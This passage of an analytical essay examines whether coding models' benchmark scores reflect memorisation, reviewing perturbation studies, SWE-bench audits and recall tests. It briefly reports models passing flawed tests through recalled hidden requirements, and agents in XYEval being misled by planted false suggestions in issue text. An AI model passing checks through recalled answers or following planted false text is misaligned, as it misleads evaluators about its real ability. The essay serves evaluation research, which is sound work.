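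The study's controls are more useful than the index. When GPT-5 reworded the original problems without changing their meaning, the average relative drop in score was zero on MBPP and 5.4 percent on BigCodeBench, compared with 11.8 and 45.9 percent for the altered problems. Four programmers who had not seen the models' results compared original problems with their altered versions. They judged 91 percent of the MBPP pairs and 79 percent of the BigCodeBench pairs equally difficult, and the rest were split almost evenly between harder and easier. Sensitivity to wording and obvious added difficulty are therefore unlikely to be the main causes of the drops on the altered problems.

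The index doesn't isolate recall. An altered problem differs from its seed in one element, so a correct answer will also resemble the old solution. For the four Llama models on BigCodeBench, similarity varied only between 0.21 and 0.24, and the index mostly followed the drop in score. Measuring whether each failed program is closer to the old solution than to the new one would be more informative.

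The index can also rise without further exposure to the problems it is measured on. When the team trained Llama 3.1 8B on solutions to some BigCodeBench problems, its index on the remaining problems rose from 0.07 to 0.18, even though the training didn't include their solutions. Zhang and colleagues therefore use "harmful memorization" to name a pattern of behaviour and don't claim that it proves a problem was in the training data.

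### Naming the buggy file from the issue alone

For repository tasks, researchers can withhold information that a model should need. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models a project's name and an issue's text, without any code or list of files, and asked them to name a file that the human fix had changed. The best model, OpenAI's o3, was right on 76 percent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified.

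That figure sounds damning, but a good guess doesn't require memory of the issue. One of the issues concerns RidgeClassifierCV in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and anyone who knows the library would look in the file on ridge regression. The comparison with other sets of issues is more telling. These are averages over the ten models:

| Source of issues | Number of issues | Correct file, all issues (%) | Correct file, issues without file paths or imports (%) |
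|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 67.0 | 58.5 |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 200 | 63.5 | 56.8 |
| Newer issues, same projects | 217 | 50.0 | 39.0 |
| Other popular Python projects | 245 | 50.4 | 37.4 |

Liang and colleagues infer that models have memorised both particular issues and the 12 projects in SWE-bench. Their results support the first claim better than the second. If familiarity with those projects were a large advantage, the models should also have done better on newer issues from them than on issues from other projects, but they did not.

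Even the evidence for recall of particular issues has gaps. The newer issues may involve more obscure bugs, or files that developers moved or created after the models' training. The team compared project size and issue length for only three of its sets, leaving out the newer issues and the other popular projects. The small difference between Verified and the rest of SWE-bench means little, because reviewers chose the Verified issues partly for their clear descriptions.

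Skill is a weaker explanation when a model reproduces exact code, since many different programs can fix the same bug. In a second test, the team deleted the functions that the human fix had changed and asked models to write them from the issue, the function names and the rest of the file. On SWE-bench Verified, 34.9 percent of the five-token sequences Claude Opus 4 wrote matched the human version. The figure was 28.7 percent for the rest of SWE-bench, 18.2 percent for newer issues and 13.9 percent for other projects.

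In a third test, the models received only the code that came before each change. They reproduced at least one changed passage exactly for 11.7 percent (o3-mini) to 31.6 percent (Claude Opus 4) of the Verified issues. This test did not include newer issues for comparison, and some changes are short enough to guess. All three tests measure models' knowledge of the benchmark, but not how much of an agent's resolve rate depends on that knowledge.

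### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI said in February 2026 that it was abandoning the benchmark it had helped to create because some tests rejected correct fixes and models had been trained on the solutions. These two problems affect perturbation studies differently.

In 35.5 percent of the 138 hard issues that the company's engineers audited, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, the tests for one issue in pylint, a tool for checking Python code, import a function called get_annotation, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked behaviour that the issue didn't describe. The tests for one issue in SymPy, a mathematics library, cover three bugs, but the issue describes only one.

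A model fails an impossible task both before and after a perturbation, so including such tasks makes the fall in percentage points smaller but does not change the relative drop. Suppose 82 of the 500 issues are impossible, and a model's score on the other 418 falls from 80 to 70 percent. Its score on all 500 falls from about 66.9 to 58.5 percent, which is 8.4 points instead of 10, but the relative drop is 12.5 percent either way.

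Memory complicates this because it lets models pass tests they would otherwise fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 issues that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one Django issue require an edit_only parameter, which the issue doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that this parameter was introduced around Django 4.1.

If a perturbation renames Django's classes and files, a model may no longer make that connection. Its score would then fall because it had lost access to a hidden requirement, even if it could repair the bug as well as before. The 31 issues amount to 6.2 points, and the smallest fall in SchrodingerRepo with all four changes was 6.0 points. The models were different, so this comparison only gives a sense of scale. Removing the flawed issues and rescoring both versions would show how much they contribute to the fall.

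OpenAI looked for memorised solutions by having GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about every issue for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the human fix, or exact details of it, for some issues. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI published examples but not how often the models reproduced fixes. In a recall test for SchrodingerRepo, Chen and colleagues found that each model could recall specific parts of the patch or tests for more than 18 percent of the Verified issues.

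Memorised fixes can make a model look either more or less robust than it is. Gemini 3 Flash produced the human fix for the Django bug that allows usernames to end in a line break when given only the issue's identification number. XYEval uses the same bug to illustrate a false suggestion, and three of the five models in its SWE-bench tests were Gemini models. A model that remembers the fix can reject the false suggestion without examining the code. A model can also use its memory to fill in details missing from an issue. Agents may therefore be easier to mislead on private code than the results on Verified suggest.

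Just because a model can produce a fix on request doesn't prove that it relies on that fix when working normally. In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 solve nine Verified issues five times each in separate sessions, on the theory that patches would be identical if recalled and vary if reasoned out. On two Django issues, including the one about usernames, the model wrote the same patch all five times, within seconds and without any analysis. The patches fitted the project's files even though the model hadn't been shown them, which is good evidence that it remembered at least the surrounding code.

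The third issue came from astropy, an astronomy library. Claude Opus 4.5 had quoted a code comment that the human fix removed, but Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned about the issue and wrote varied patches that didn't closely match the fix. The newer model may remember less, or it may not use what it remembers. Identical patches are also ambiguous evidence of memorisation, because a short, obvious fix leaves little room for variety. The fix for the username bug, for example, changes only the last character of two text patterns. Song reports a perfect separation between recalled and reasoned solutions, but assigned some issues to these groups after seeing how the model behaved, so the result needs to be tested on new issues.

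SWE-Bench Pro has less contamination but doesn't solve the problem of faulty items. In OpenAI's later audit, human reviewers judged 34.1 percent of the benchmark's public tasks broken, compared with 27.4 percent for an automated review. The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little. Human reviewers chose this fault more often than any other for 9.4 percent of all the tasks, while the automated review found it in 4.1 percent. An agent partly misled by a false hint can still pass such tests. Some of the original prompts also point towards the wrong behaviour, so a study that adds a false hint to them has no clean baseline. The blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task whose tests expect an "is not one of" operator to behave like "is one of", so an agent that follows the requirements fails.

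### When a stable score hides recall

A score that doesn't fall when a problem is reworded doesn't rule out recall, because the model may still recognise it. Rewording the issues in SchrodingerRepo left two models' scores unchanged, although both had shown clear recall of most of the issues. In the experiments with garbled LeetCode problems, high scores on unreadable text were the evidence of memorisation. A robustness study that included only the old problems could have reported the same scores as strong tolerance of noise.

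*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (2025) compares many ways of rewriting contaminated benchmarks, using general question-answering suites rather than code. Minor edits kept results close to those on the original questions but removed little of the contaminated models' advantage. Larger edits removed more of it, but the results matched the original benchmark less well. Researchers who edit a problem lightly to keep it valid therefore also leave it easier for a contaminated model to recognise.

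A perturbation that changes the task's meaning is a better test of memorisation, because the remembered answer to the original task then fails. But a model that passes may still be reusing a memorised loop and changing only its condition, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary programming skill.

The amount of work an agent does can also suggest familiarity that its score does not show. With all four changes in SchrodingerRepo applied, GPT-5.4-mini used 255 percent more input tokens on the Verified issues but only 22 percent more on the newer ones.

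### Short functions and repositories as evidence

HumanEval and MBPP allow much cleaner experiments than SWE-bench. A researcher can change one word in a short problem, work out the new answer by hand, and check whether a failed program solves the seed problem instead. Running each version many times takes little compute. But both suites date from 2021, and models have had years of exposure to them.

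That exposure matters less for perturbations that change a problem's meaning than for rewordings. Separately, when a model's original score is high, random changes between pass and fail tend to look like harm from the edit. GPT-5-mini failed only six of the original HumanEval problems, so an edit could raise its score by at most 3.7 points but lower it by up to 96.

Repository tasks are closer to real work, but their results are noisier. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the gap between an agent's best and worst scores in ten identical runs of SWE-bench Verified ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across agents. Many of the losses in perturbation studies are no larger than these gaps. Repeating the runs takes many tokens. DeepSeek-v4-Flash used an average of 3.7 million input tokens per issue in SchrodingerRepo's fully altered repositories, or about 1.9 billion for all 500 issues. Detecting a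 difference of 2 points would take nine runs, or about 17 billion input tokens.

Agents can also run tests and correct themselves, so their final score reflects both the initial mistake and any recovery from it. In XYEval, agents told to follow false suggestions still resolved at least half of the Verified issues. The final result matters most to someone choosing a coding agent. A researcher who wants to know whether the false text misled the model needs to examine its early steps or ask it for a diagnosis before it can run anything.

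Both kinds of suite lack good human baselines. The four researchers in the study of garbled problems only estimated what they could understand. Two programmers solved one question from each Turbulence template, but they did so to find faults in the questions. In the other studies, people mostly checked whether altered problems were valid, natural or equally difficult. None of these experiments appears to have timed programmers on both original and altered versions.

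Without such a comparison, researchers can't tell how much of a fall in score any competent reader would also show. A small experiment could measure this for renamed repositories. Programmers who had never worked on Django would look for the same bugs, half of them with the original names and half with names like LedgerSuite. If the second group took much longer, the renaming would be removing information that any reader finds useful, and memorisation would be needed to explain only the part of a model's fall in score beyond that effect.
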